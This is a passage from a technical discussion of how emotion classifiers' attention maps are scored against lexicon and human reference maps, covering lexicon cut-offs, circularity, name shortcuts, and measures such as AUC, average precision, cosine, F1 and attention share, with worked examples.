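An intensity cut-off can thin out a large lexicon by giving a word a 1 only if its highest emotion score reaches a certain value. The right value is hard to find in DepecheMood++. Araque and colleagues list the scores of seven sample words, including "dead" (.29 for sad), "warning" (.30 for afraid) and "rapist" (.37 for angry). All seven pass a cut-off of .25, and none passes .5.

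High cut-offs also favour rare words. If a word appears in only one article, its scores are almost the same as that article's votes, while a common word's scores are flatter because they are averaged over thousands of articles. Anoop and colleagues tried cut-offs of .25, .5 and .75 when they used DepecheMood++ scores as input to simpler prediction models. The predictions got worse as the cut-off rose, which they attribute to lower coverage.

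A cut-off chosen for one lexicon can't be used for another. In NRC Affect Intensity, an anger score of .5 is the middle of the scale, and a word can score high for several emotions at once. In DepecheMood++, a score of .5 means one emotion outweighs the other seven combined.

The researcher must also decide whether to mark all emotion words or only those that fit the predicted class. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Delicious soup, rude waiter" as negative. A map that marks both "delicious" and "rude" tests whether the model attends to emotional language. A map that marks only "rude" tests whether it attends to words that support its prediction, but penalizes a classifier that attends to "delicious" and counts it as evidence against the negative label. Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

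Class-specific maps also need the lexicon's emotion labels to match the classifier's. Rappler's readers couldn't vote for surprise, so Staiano and Guerini paired that category with "inspired", a match they describe as suboptimal. A map for surprise would therefore mark words from uplifting stories. Anoop and colleagues' model predicts a distribution over five emotions, so a researcher would also have to decide which of them count as predicted. Anoop and colleagues' own maps mark all lexicon words.

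### The same voters on both sides

Anoop and colleagues collected the articles and emotion labels in the REN datasets from Rappler's Mood Meter widget, and the scores in DepecheMood++ also come from Mood Meter votes. EmoWordNet isn't an independent check, because its scores derive from the original DepecheMood, which used the same votes.

The articles themselves overlap little. The original DepecheMood used Rappler articles up to 3 June 2013, while REN-10k covers 2014 to 2019 and RENh-4k covers 2015 to 2018. The larger collection behind DepecheMood++ comes from *Deep Feelings* (Guerini and Staiano, May 2015), a conference paper based on about a year's worth of articles. That collection may share some articles from 2014 with REN-10k, but hardly any with RENh-4k.

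Even so, the classifier and the lexicon both reflect which words accompany which votes on one website. Suppose Rappler's readers regularly react with anger to stories about traffic. The classifier learns to treat "traffic" as a sign of anger, and the lexicon gives it a high anger score. If the attention then falls on "traffic", it agrees with the lexicon because both reflect the habits of Rappler's readers, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that "traffic" is an emotional word.

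How much the circularity matters depends on the rule for marking words. If every lexicon word gets a 1, the votes have no effect, and the marked words are just those Rappler used often enough to be included. If the researcher adds a cut-off or marks only words for the predicted emotion, the votes decide which words get a 1, and the circularity becomes serious. The natural remedy for excessive coverage therefore makes the circularity worse. The SemEval headlines avoid this problem because they come from other news outlets and six separate annotators rated them. The NRC lexicon avoids it on all three datasets.

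### Where the marks go wrong

A lexicon has the same entry for a word regardless of the sentence it appears in. Staiano and Guerini give the example of a report that a dangerous killer escaped a month ago but was recently arrested, which is a relief to read. Swapping "escaped" and "arrested" makes the report frightening, but the words are the same, so they get the same marks. Staiano and Guerini also mention "killing cancer", which is good news even though both words are grim.

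Negation and sarcasm do less damage to a map that marks all emotion words than to one that marks only the words for a text's class. If a positive review says "not rude", a map of all emotion words marks "rude", while a map of positive words marks neither word. In the sarcastic complaint "Lovely, another hour on hold", a map of all emotion words marks "lovely", but a map of negative words misses it. Readers can also disagree about a text. Annotators recorded both joy and sadness for the SemEval headline "Taliban leader killed in airstrike", and "killed" could explain either.

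Words with several senses cause errors in both kinds of map. "Cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for beer. Mohammad told the workers to judge the sense strongly tied to the emotion, so "mad" has the score of its angry sense even in a text about mental illness. The SemEval headline "Apple revs up Mac attacks on Vista" can cause several errors. "Attacks" refers to advertising or rivalry between companies, and "Apple" and "Vista" are also ordinary words that a large lexicon is likely to contain.

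The recogniser can miss names in lower-case text, and it may tag ordinary words as names in headlines that capitalise every word. If it misses "Apple" but the lexicon contains "apple", the word still gets its 1 for the wrong reason, and the error wouldn't be visible in a combined map.

In *Hell Hath No Fury?*, Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021) found that the NRC Emotion Lexicon links emotions to many words that should be neutral in most contexts, including "stone", "mountain" and "lesbian". The entry for "lesbian" is the most worrying. If a classifier has learned to connect the word with negative emotions and the map marks it, the classifier's attention to it will count as a success, which makes a prejudice look plausible.

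### Names as evidence or as a shortcut

Marking names is most justified when the task is to predict how readers will feel, because news about a hated politician or a beloved athlete can stir people without using emotional words. In one story, Anoop and colleagues' model attended to "Lillard", the name of an American basketball player. They believe the name may have contributed to high predicted joy for some readers and anger for others. The SemEval headline "Toshiba Portege R400" is only a product name, and it was the only headline for which Badaro and colleagues found no emotion score in either of their lexicons.

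But a classifier can also rely on a name and ignore the rest of the story. Suppose most training articles about a singer report prizes and concerts, and their readers voted "happy". The classifier can then predict joy whenever the singer's name appears, and it will usually be right. When a headline reports the singer's death, the name still pushes the prediction towards joy. A good reader would also use the name, but would interpret it together with the word "dies".

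Test accuracy may not reveal the shortcut. Anoop and colleagues split each dataset into 60 percent training, 20 percent validation and 20 percent test texts, and they mention no separation by date or person. The same names can therefore appear in both training and test articles, with similar reactions each time, so a model that memorised the names would do well on the test set.

The reference map has a 1 for the singer whether the model combined the name with the news or ignored the news, so high agreement on names can come from either careful reading or memorisation. Replacing the singer with an unknown person would help to tell the two apart.

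A researcher can mark emotion words and names in separate maps. Anoop and colleagues merge them into one map and report scores only for the combination, so a reader can't see how much each contributed. Separate maps would take no extra annotation, and the researcher could still merge them afterwards. Words that belong to both groups, such as a politician's name in an unfiltered Rappler lexicon, should go into the names map only.

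### Do people find lexicon words convincing?

Lexicon scores correlate with how readers react to whole texts. Araque and colleagues averaged the DepecheMood++ scores of the words in each SemEval headline and compared the results with the human ratings. The mean correlation over five emotions was .43, which is good for such a simple method, since agreement between the annotators themselves, as reported by Staiano and Guerini, averages about .56 over the same emotions. But a reference map that marks every word found in the lexicon discards the scores, and even if a headline's average score predicts its ratings well, that doesn't show that any particular word in it was decisive.

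Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, tested individual words. They had several kinds of models learn sentiment and emotion from labelled texts, turned each model into a lexicon and showed crowd workers its top 100 words for each category. A word counted as reasonable if at least 80 percent of the responses said that it described the sentiment or emotion or was related to it. These are the best results and those of a simple baseline, which correlates the frequency of each word with the labels:

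| Words rated reasonable | Best lexicon | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words occurring at least five times | 63.7% | 32.9% |
| Sentiment, words occurring once | 37.2% | 7.0% |
| Emotion, words occurring at least five times | 23.2% | 13.0% |
| Emotion, words occurring once | 16.6% | 2.2% |

People found even the strongest entries in the best emotion lexicon convincing less than a quarter of the time. Geng and colleagues didn't test DepecheMood++, but its method is closer to their baseline than to any of their trained models, and the baseline did worst in all four comparisons. A reference map built from tens of thousands of such entries, most ranked far below the top 100, very probably marks many words that no reader would highlight.

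In the same study, Geng and colleagues report that lexicon scores identify explanatory words more reliably than SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among the input words according to how the output changes when some of them are missing. They compared the words highlighted in example sentences by their best-rated lexicon, learned from Yelp reviews, and by SHAP applied to a transformer trained on the same reviews. They set thresholds so that each method highlighted a similar number of words. SHAP often picked neutral words next to the emotional ones, and sometimes punctuation. The lexicon avoided these but marked "fabulous" as positive in "anything but fabulous".

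This is weak support for using a lexicon as the standard. The comparison with SHAP rests on inspecting examples, with no ratings or error counts, and the crowd workers in the other experiment saw single words without a sentence. Geng and colleagues want lexicons to "explain the world", meaning the connection between words and feelings in general, and they distinguish this from explaining a model. When SHAP highlights a neutral word, the highlight may be an error, or the transformer may have used that word.

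## Scoring the ranking with AUC

Attention weights and the ones and zeros of a reference map are on different scales, so the difference between them means little. AUC avoids this problem by using only the order of the weights. It is the main measure of agreement in Sen and colleagues' study of restaurant reviews, and it works for any reference map that marks some words but not others.

### Counting pairs of words

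Take every pair that consists of one marked and one unmarked word from the same text. A pair scores 1 if the marked word has more attention, ½ if the two are level and 0 if the unmarked word has more. AUC is the average score over all pairs. For a text with P marked and N unmarked words,

AUC = (wins + ½ · ties) / (P · N)

The soup review has two marked words and eight unmarked ones, which makes 16 pairs. "Cold" (.35) ranks above all eight unmarked words. "Rude" (.10) ranks above five, ties with "waiter" and ranks below "soup" and "not". The AUC is therefore (8 + 5.5) / 16 = .844.

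The missing 2.5 points consist of one point each for "soup" and "not" and half a point for "waiter". No word accounts for a larger loss than "not", yet a careful reader would want the classifier to attend to it. If the reference map also marked "not", the same attention weights would score 19.5 / 21 = .929.

### The same number as an area

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve in question is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, we choose a threshold and select every word whose weight is at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of marked words selected, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked words selected. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these points for the soup review:

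| Threshold | Newly selected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| .35 | cold | .5 | 0 |
| .15 | not | .5 | .125 |
| .12 | soup | .5 | .25 |
| .10 | waiter, rude | 1 | .375 |
| .08 | but | 1 | .5 |
| .03 | was, was | 1 | .75 |
| .02 | The, the | 1 | 1 |

We plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and join the points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0). The area under the flat stretch, up to a false positive rate of .25, is .25 × .5 = .125. The sloping stretch adds .125 × .75 = .094, and the rest adds .625, for a total of .844.

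The two methods agree because the square that contains the curve can be divided into P × N equal cells, one for each pair. Marked words correspond to rows from bottom to top, and unmarked words to columns from left to right, both in order of attention. Selecting a marked word moves the curve up one row, and selecting an unmarked word moves it right one column. A cell is below the curve exactly when its marked word was selected before its unmarked word. When the two words tie, the curve crosses their cell diagonally and leaves half of it below. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) attributes the general result to a 1975 paper by Bamber.

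### What the order leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives this as one reason for the AUC's popularity. Attention weights tend to be smaller in longer texts, but this doesn't affect the AUC, which compares each word only with others in the same text.

Measures that use a fixed threshold need more preparation than AUC. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) rescales each attention map so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, then reports how many marked words lie above .5 and how many unmarked words lie below it. In the soup review, only "cold" would exceed .5, because "not" rescales to .39.

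AUC ignores the size of the weights. If we shrank every weight's distance from the average of .10 to a hundredth of what it was, "cold" would have .1025, "not" .1005 and "the" .0992. The classifier would then weight the ten words almost equally, but the AUC would still be .844. It would also be .844 if "cold" had .90 and the other nine words shared the remaining .10 in their old proportions.

AUC should be computed from unrounded weights, since a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. The tie between "rude" and "waiter" might exist only because the table in the first section rounds the weights to two decimals. The AUC would be .875 if "rude" were slightly ahead and .813 if "waiter" were.

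Perfectly uniform attention makes every pair a tie and scores exactly .5. A random ranking also scores .5 on average, so a score of .5 could mean either that attention is uniform or that it varies in a way unrelated to the marks.

### Texts that have no AUC

If every word of a text is marked, or none is, there are no pairs to count and the formula divides zero by zero. This is common with some reference maps. By the previous section's estimate, DepecheMood++ leaves a word unmarked in at most about 340 of the 1,246 SemEval headlines, so only these could have an AUC.

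Human highlight maps can cause the same problem. For each review, Sen and colleagues built a stricter map of only the words that all three annotators highlighted. These maps average five words in 50-word reviews, so some may well be empty. Sen and colleagues don't state a rule for reviews with empty maps.

The rule for scoring headlines with no unmarked words can affect the mean AUC more than the attention does. Suppose the 340 headlines that have an unmarked word average .70. Leaving out the other 906 keeps the mean at .70. Counting each of them as .5 lowers it to .55, and counting each as a perfect match, on the grounds that no attention fell on an unmarked word, raises it to .92. Leaving them out is the most honest choice because they contain no information about the ranking, but the paper must report how many texts remain. Those texts are not a random sample, since longer headlines are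 more likely to contain an unmarked word.

### When the scored map is binary

Some models select words instead of weighting them, and one person's highlights can also be scored against another's. In both cases, the scored map contains only ones and zeros, and most pairs may be ties. The AUC then depends only on sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the share of unmarked words that were not selected).

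Call them Se and Sp, and draw one marked and one unmarked word at random. There are three ways to score points:

- The marked word is selected and the unmarked word isn't. This has probability Se · Sp and scores 1.
- Both words are selected. This has probability Se · (1 − Sp) and scores ½.
- Neither word is selected. This has probability (1 − Se) · Sp and scores ½.

Adding these up gives

AUC = Se · Sp + ½ Se (1 − Sp) + ½ (1 − Se) Sp = ½ (Se + Sp)

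because the products of Se and Sp cancel.

We can make the soup map binary by keeping only the top words. With "cold" alone, the AUC is (.5 + 1) / 2 = .75. With the top three words it is .625, and with all five words at .10 or above it is .813. The original weights scored .844, so making the map binary lowers the AUC by between .03 and .22 in this example, depending on the cut-off.

Scores for binary maps and for continuous maps therefore don't belong in the same ranking. Sen and colleagues report both in one table. In 50-word reviews, the attention of their two-directional network, which is continuous, scores .69 to .70 against individual annotators. Their "rationale" model, which selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone, produces binary maps and scores .62 to .63. They acknowledge that this difference in map type favours attention. The table's scores between pairs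 of annotators also come from binary maps, which matters if they are used as a ceiling for the network. A fairer comparison would keep only the network's top k words, where k is the number the annotator highlighted. Sen and colleagues do this for another measure, which compares parts of speech.

### One score per text or one for all words

Sen and colleagues compute an AUC for each review and then average over reviews. Pooling the words of all texts into one list and computing a single AUC instead would bring back the problem of text length.

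Suppose a dataset has two texts, a five-word review with four marked words and a hundred-word review with ten. If the classifier attends uniformly within each text, each word has a weight of .20 in the short review and .01 in the long one, and each review has an AUC of .5. When the words are pooled, however, the four marked words from the short review outrank the 90 unmarked words from the long one, and the AUC rises to .64. The classifier still shows no preference for marked words. The score rises only because marked words make up a larger share of the short review, where every word has a higher weight.

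Averaging per text has the smaller drawback of counting every text equally. A headline with one marked and one unmarked word can only score 0, .5 or 1, yet it influences the mean as much as a long review with 1,600 pairs. A compromise is to count pairs only within texts, then divide the total points by the total number of pairs. This avoids comparing weights across texts, but long texts dominate the result because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length. For most purposes, averaging per text is better, provided the dataset has enough texts to even out the noise.

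### Average precision

Much of the later work on human highlights uses the area under the precision-recall curve instead. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and scored continuous maps this way. Recall is the same as the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the selected words that are marked, so a wrong word near the top of the ranking lowers it much more than one further down.

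Average precision is the standard way to calculate this area in steps. It lowers the threshold as before and adds up

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

where Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision at step k. Only steps that select a marked word contribute. In the soup review, "cold" enters first, with a precision of 1, and raises recall from 0 to .5. "Rude" and "waiter" enter together, when two of the five selected words are marked, so the precision is .4. The average precision is .5 × 1 + .5 × .4 = .70. Had "rude" entered just before "waiter", it would have been .75.

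Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, calculate this number for each text and average it over the dataset, as Sen and colleagues do with AUC. The result is called mean average precision.

Unlike AUC, average precision has no fixed chance level. Uniform attention scores the base rate, which is .20 for the soup review. A random ranking of the same ten words scores .37 on average, because a marked word that lands near the top by luck earns a lot. In a text of 100 words with the same base rate, the random average falls to .23. A raw score is therefore meaningless without the chance level beside it, as four of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets show:

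| Dataset | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | .417 | .259 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | .606 | .594 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | .235 | .244 |
| Clinical trial reports (Evidence Inference) | .506 | .014 |

The attention on common-sense questions has the highest score but is hardly better than chance. The movie reviews show a real advantage.

The very high score for clinical trial reports is probably an artefact of how the software joins the points on the curve. Many programs connect them with straight lines and start the curve at a precision of 1. If all words tie, the curve has only two points, and the area under it is (1 + base rate) / 2. With a base rate of .014 that is .507, almost exactly the reported .506. DeYoung and colleagues don't discuss this, but they found that deleting the most attended words from these reports changed the model's output no more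 than deleting random ones, which fits this explanation.

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten popular programs. On one set of predictions with many ties, the programs returned six different AUPRC values between .416 and .684, while most of them agreed on AUC. Chen and colleagues advise against drawing straight lines between tied scores and want papers to name the program, its version and its method. The problem affects the attention test because ferret, a toolkit for evaluating explanations of text classifiers, uses the straight-line method. That method barely changes the soup review's score, from .70 to .68, but raises the score of uniform attention from .20 to .60.

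### Whether rare marked words call for average precision

Suppose a review has 200 words, and the two marked words rank 11th and 12th by attention. Each ranks above 188 of the 198 unmarked words, so the AUC is .95. Yet highlighting the ten words with the most attention would miss both marked words. The average precision is .13, which gives a much better idea of what a reader would see.

Examples like this have led to a common rule that the precision-recall area is better than AUC whenever positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because even a large number of false positives is a small share of a huge number of negatives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) makes the same point about the false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues chose the precision-recall area partly because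 annotators highlight only a few words. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a paper on predicting missing connections in networks, also recommends it, after finding that the two measures often ranked methods differently when negatives outnumbered positives ten to one.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule. For a ranking without ties, they show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

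AUC = 1 − mean(F)

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − b) · mean(F / S)

The means are taken over the marked words. For each marked word, F is the share of unmarked words selected by the time it is selected, S is the share of all words selected by then, and b is the base rate. Dividing by S gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because S is small there.

In a ten-word text whose marked words rank 2nd and 10th, moving either word up one place raises the AUC by .0625. Average precision rises from .35 to .60 when the 2nd word moves to the top, but only to .36 when the last word moves to 9th. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on which errors matter, however rare the positives are. They recommend AUC when the use is unknown and the precision-recall area for tasks such as information retrieval, where only the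 top results count. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that state the common rule of preferring the precision-recall area when positives are rare, 167 of them without any citation.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). They drew the scores of positives and negatives from fixed distributions and changed only the proportions, from 1:1 to 1:99. The AUC stayed the same, but average precision dropped sharply. Subtracting the chance level from average precision, or dividing by it, didn't make the values comparable across proportions, because the effect of imbalance depends on the classifier.

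But this stability holds only if the added negatives resemble the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives with very low scores, AUC rose and average precision didn't change. Texts contain many such easy negatives. If we delete the stop words from the soup review, the AUC falls from .844 to .625, while average precision rises from .70 to .75 because "not" is one of the deleted words. Adding the 40 padding tokens from the section on extracting attention to the full review would raise the AUC to .974 and leave average precision at .70.

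When only the top of the ranking matters, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC, which measures the area up to a false positive rate of, say, 0.1. This works for long documents but not for short ones like the soup review, where a tenth of the unmarked words is less than one word.

The choice between average precision and AUC should depend on how the attention map is used. Average precision is suitable when the map shows readers a few highlighted words, while AUC evaluates the whole ranking. AUC is also safer for comparing reference maps that mark different proportions of the words. If a large lexicon marks 90 percent of the words, uniform attention already has an average precision of .90, and even a perfect ranking can add only .10.

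## Scoring with cosine similarity, hit rate and share of attention

AUC and average precision use only the order of the attention weights. Cosine similarity and share of attention also depend on the size of the weights, which readers notice when a text is shaded by attention. Hit rate reduces each weight to a yes or no, so it needs a rule for when a word counts as attended.

### Cosine similarity

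Cosine similarity treats the two maps as vectors and measures the angle between them. It divides the sum of the products, Σ αᵢrᵢ, by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The reference map r contains only ones and zeros, so the sum of products is simply S, the share of attention on marked words. With P marked words, the formula becomes

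cosine = S / (√P · √Σαᵢ²)

In the soup review, "cold" and "rude" have .35 + .10 = .45 of the attention. The ten squared weights add up to .1884, whose square root is .434. The cosine is .45 / (1.414 × .434) = .733.

Neither map has negative entries, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and .733 looks good. But uniform attention doesn't score 0. If each of n words has a weight of 1/n, then S is P/n and the length of the attention vector is 1/√n, which gives

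cosine of uniform attention = √(P/n) = √b

where b is the base rate. For the soup review this is √.2 = .447. If the reference map marked 80 percent of the words, uniform attention would score .894, well above the soup classifier's .733, without favouring any word. Cosines from two lexicons with different coverage are therefore not comparable.

The cosine is 1 only when all marked words get equal weight and other words get none. If the soup classifier put all its attention on "cold", a marked word, the cosine would still fall slightly, to .707, because "rude", the other marked word, would get none.

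Large weights affect cosine similarity much more than small ones, and this can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two classifiers read "Cold soup and a rude waiter", in which people have marked "cold" and "rude" as decisive.

| | Cold | soup | and | a | rude | waiter | AUC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .70 | .07 | .06 | .06 | .04 | .07 | .50 | .73 |
| Model B | .18 | .16 | .16 | .16 | .18 | .16 | 1.00 | .62 |

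Model A gives "rude" less attention than "and", so its AUC is no better than chance. Its cosine is still higher than model B's because it puts a single large weight on "cold". Model B ranks both marked words first, but its weights are so even that its cosine barely exceeds the .58 of uniform attention. On a shaded display, a reader would see one dark word for model A and almost no pattern for model B.

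### Hit rate

The hit rate, or recall, is the fraction of marked words that count as attended. If only the two most attended words of the soup review, "cold" and "not", count as attended, they include one of the two marked words, so the hit rate is 1/2.

Replacing each attended word's weight with 1 gives a binary cosine for the same selection. For k attended words, it equals hits / √(k · P), which here is 1 / √(2 · 2) = .5.

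In *REDAffectiveLM*, a follow-up to Anoop and colleagues' study of readers' emotions, Kadan, P and colleagues (2023) use both scores, which they call "word probability" and "word similarity". They count a word as attended if its weight is not zero. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every word counts as attended and the hit rate is 1 whatever the model does. A hit rate below 1 must have another cause, such as rounding or words that never reached the model. For a ten-word text with two decisive words, the binary cosine would be 2 / √(10 · 2) = .447, the same as the cosine of uniform attention.

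Kadan and colleagues, however, score a hybrid map, which is an attention map with every unmarked word removed, instead of the full map. If the hybrid map contains h hits, its binary cosine is h / √(h · P) = √(h/P), the square root of the hit rate. For a single text, the cosine and the hit rate therefore give the same information, and attention to unmarked words can't lower either.

### Rules for what counts as attended

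A fixed threshold is simple, but its results depend heavily on text length. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) mentions earlier work that counted a token as important if its score exceeded 0.1. Attention weights sum to 1, so at most nine words can exceed 0.1, however long the text is. Uniform attention has a hit rate of 1 in a nine-word text, where every weight is 0.11, and 0 in a ten-word text. A threshold set at a multiple of the average weight, such as 2/n for a text of n words, avoids this jump.

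Taking only the top k words limits the number of hits to k, so even perfect attention can't reach a hit rate of 1 if a text has more than k marked words. A random ranking has an average hit rate of k/n, where n is the number of words in the text, so with k = 5 it scores .50 in a ten-word review and .05 in a hundred-word one. In the sentence-pair dataset that Kamp and colleagues used, inputs had between 5 and 113 tokens, so the top five would be all of the shortest input and 4 percent of the longest. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a high k includes unimportant tokens and artificially raises agreement.

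A percentile rule selects a fixed share of each text, which keeps the chance hit rate constant. The medical study *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* uses the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of attention and measures what proportion of the selected words people had marked. Its test reports average 549 words, and the marked passages about 13. At that length, the 90th percentile selects 55 words, of which at most 24 percent can be marked. The 98th percentile selects 11 words, all of which can be marked. The score can therefore rise with the percentile even if the attention is no better near the top. The rule is too coarse for short texts, since the top 10 percent of the soup review is one word.

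Selecting the same number of words as are marked in the reference map removes both problems. A perfect ranking then always scores 1, and a random one scores the base rate on average. This is the best default for comparing models, although you can't use it to choose how many words to highlight for a reader when no reference map exists.

Kamp and colleagues propose a rule that needs no reference map. It selects a word if the word's score is higher than both neighbours' and above the text's average. They tested the rule on other word-importance scores rather than attention. With two of these, it selected an average of 4.5 and 7.3 tokens, compared with about 4 that people highlighted. In the soup review, the rule would select "soup", "cold" and "not", but not "rude", because the neighbouring "not" has more attention. The rule is meant to treat neighbouring high scores as one signal, but this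 counts as a miss if the lexicon marks only "rude".

### Precision and token F1

Hit rate can't fall when the rule selects more words. Precision supplies the missing penalty, and token F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The binary cosine of a full map equals √(precision · hit rate), so it also combines the two. Here are the scores for the soup review as we select more words.

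| Words counted as attended | Hit rate | Precision | Token F1 | Binary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | .50 | 1.00 | .67 | .71 |
| cold, not | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| cold, not, soup | .50 | .33 | .40 | .41 |
| cold, not, soup, waiter, rude | 1.00 | .40 | .57 | .63 |
| all ten words | 1.00 | .20 | .33 | .45 |

The same attention gives an F1 from .33 to .67 depending on the rule for selecting words, so a score reported without that rule is nearly meaningless. When the number of selected words equals the number of marked words, as in the second row, all four measures have the same value.

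Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, report F1 in two ways. The first selects as many top-scored words as people marked, and the second averages F1 over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5 percent of words to the top 95 percent. Averaging avoids choosing a single cut-off, but it narrows the range of possible scores. In a text with 20 marked words out of 100, a perfect ranking would average only .58 and a random one about .26. On movie reviews, their model trained on human highlights averaged .514, against .326 for random scores. When the number of selected words matched the number people marked, the figures were .626 and .312, a much wider gap.

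### Overlap of spans

People often highlight phrases, but token F1 treats three scattered words the same as three words in a row. Span overlap compares runs of consecutive words. It is based on intersection over union (IoU), the number of words two spans share divided by the number that appear in either.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which a human span counts as found if some selected span has an IoU above .5 with it. Suppose a reader highlights "cold" and "not rude" in the soup review, while the two most attended words are "cold" and "not". The first span matches perfectly. The second has an IoU of exactly .5 and counts as a miss, so the F1 over spans is .5. If the rule were "at least .5", the F1 would be 1.

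Brinner and Zarrieß avoid this sharp cutoff by giving partial credit. They take each span's highest IoU with any span in the other set, average these values separately for selected and human spans, and combine the two averages as in F1. The example then scores .75.

Scoring by words or by spans can change which method scores higher. Brinner and Zarrieß used movie reviews to compare two ways of measuring a word's importance from changes in the output, with the number of selected words matched to the human marks. Shapley value sampling, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of other words, scored higher on token F1 than occlusion, which blanks out parts of the text (.426 to .377). It scored lower on span overlap (.020 to .079), and they note that it tends to pick a few important words spread across the text.

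Span overlap suits human highlights better than lexicon marks. A lexicon mostly marks isolated words. If it marks "rude" and the selected span is "not rude", the IoU is only .5, so including the negation turns a hit into a miss.

Attention maps show a similar conflict between measures. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained hate speech classifiers on human highlights in several ways. Here are two versions of one method on English posts:

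| Highlights used in training | Span overlap | Token F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that most annotators chose | .141 | .504 | .745 |
| Words that any annotator chose | .495 | .534 | .239 |

The second version scores much higher on spans and much lower on the precision-recall area. Across all their English configurations, the correlation between these two measures was .01. There were only about ten configurations, so the true correlation could be quite different, but reporting only one measure could still have made either version look better. The reference maps may add to the disagreement, because Muscato and colleagues say their precision-recall area uses graded marks that reflect how many annotators chose each word.

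Their paper also shows why a measure's name is not enough. Its appendix defines the span score as 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), computed on all selected and all marked words of a text, which is algebraically the same as token F1. For the top two words of the soup review, the IoU is 1/3 and both formulas give .5. The table's .141 and .504 can't both come from these definitions, so they almost certainly computed the span scores with the IoU threshold that the main text mentions.

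### Share of attention and the base rate

The share of attention on marked words needs no rule for what counts as attended. It is .45 for the soup review. Uniform attention would give a share equal to the base rate, so dividing by the base rate shows how far the model departs from it:

ratio = S / b = .45 / .2 = 2.25

In the soup review, marked words receive 2.25 times as much attention as they would if the classifier spread it evenly. This ratio is 1 for uniform attention at every base rate, which makes it easier to read than cosine. Cosine equals the ratio times √b times an evenness factor, 1 / (√n · √Σαᵢ²), which is 1 for uniform attention and smaller for concentrated attention. Here that gives 2.25 × .447 × .729 = .733. Reporting the ratio and the base rate separately is clearer than combining them in a cosine.

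However, the ratio can't exceed 1/b. This limit is 5 for the soup review but only 1.25 when 80 percent of the words are marked, so a low ratio may reflect a lexicon that marks nearly everything. When ratios are averaged across texts, a few texts with very few marked words can dominate the mean because their ratios can be so high. For example, if a hundred-word text has one marked word with .10 of the attention, its ratio is 10. Dividing the average share by the average base rate is more stable.

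The ratio also doesn't measure how the attention is divided among the marked words. "Cold" receives .35 of the .45 and "rude" receives .10, but the ratio would still be 2.25 if "cold" received all .45.

### Emotion words in language models

Two studies from October 2026 apply ratios of this kind to large language models. In *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry emotional information in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in an emotional cue, such as a "delicious" or a "rotten" cake. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single head's output with that head's output on the other prompt, and measured how much the predicted emotion changed. Of the heads that affected the prediction, they kept those that put the most weight on content words in 200 dialogues.

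They then tested whether these heads favour words in the NRC Emotion Lexicon. For each dialogue turn with at least one such word, they took the 30 percent of content words that a head attended to most, and divided the share of emotion words among them by the share of emotion words in the whole turn. This ratio counts words instead of adding up attention weights. In the soup review, the top 30 percent of all ten words are "cold", "not" and "soup", so the ratio is (1/3) / .2 = 1.67 instead of 2.25.

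| Heads | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (4, 10 and 20 heads) | 1.575 | 1.370 | 1.384 |
| Random, late layers | 1.373 | 1.064 | 1.195 |
| Random, middle layers | 1.346 | 1.157 | 1.228 |
| Random, early layers | 1.224 | 1.083 | 1.092 |

The selected heads have the highest ratio in each model, but all nine groups of random heads also score above 1. The selected heads' ratios are only 13 to 18 percent higher than those of the best random group, and Tang and colleagues give no error margins for these averages. Without the random heads for comparison, 1.575 would have looked like a much stronger preference for emotion words.

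Part of the general excess may come from the definition of content words. The filter removes punctuation, special tokens, pronouns, question words and prepositions, but its description doesn't list articles, auxiliary verbs or conjunctions. If "the" and "was" stay in the comparison, any head that attends more to meaningful words than to grammatical ones will score above 1, whether or not it responds to emotion.

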